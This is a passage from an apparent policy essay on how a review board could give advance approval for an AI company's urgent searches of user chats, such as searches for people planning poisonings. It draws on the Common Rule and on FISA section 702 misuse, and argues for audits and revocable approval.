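The Saturday search would fall within this approval, even though the company had never used those search terms. The company would report the new method to the board afterwards. It would need separate approval to train a generative model on the chats it found or to lend them to researchers, since neither use is urgent. The Common Rule has a similar exception that lets researchers change an approved study at once to remove an immediate hazard to its subjects.

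The board would be authorising a security practice rather than waiving consent. It would apply a different standard and could weigh the danger to possible victims.

American intelligence law shows how such an approval can go wrong. Each year, under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court reviews the government's procedures for spying on foreigners abroad. It doesn't approve each target, so the agencies can act quickly. But according to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI improperly searched the resulting data more than 278,000 times.

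Advance approval needs regular audits, and the board must be able to narrow or withdraw it. If auditors found that staff were opening fiction writers' chats out of curiosity, the board could require a second person's agreement before anyone opened a chat about fiction. The automated search for people planning real poisonings could continue.
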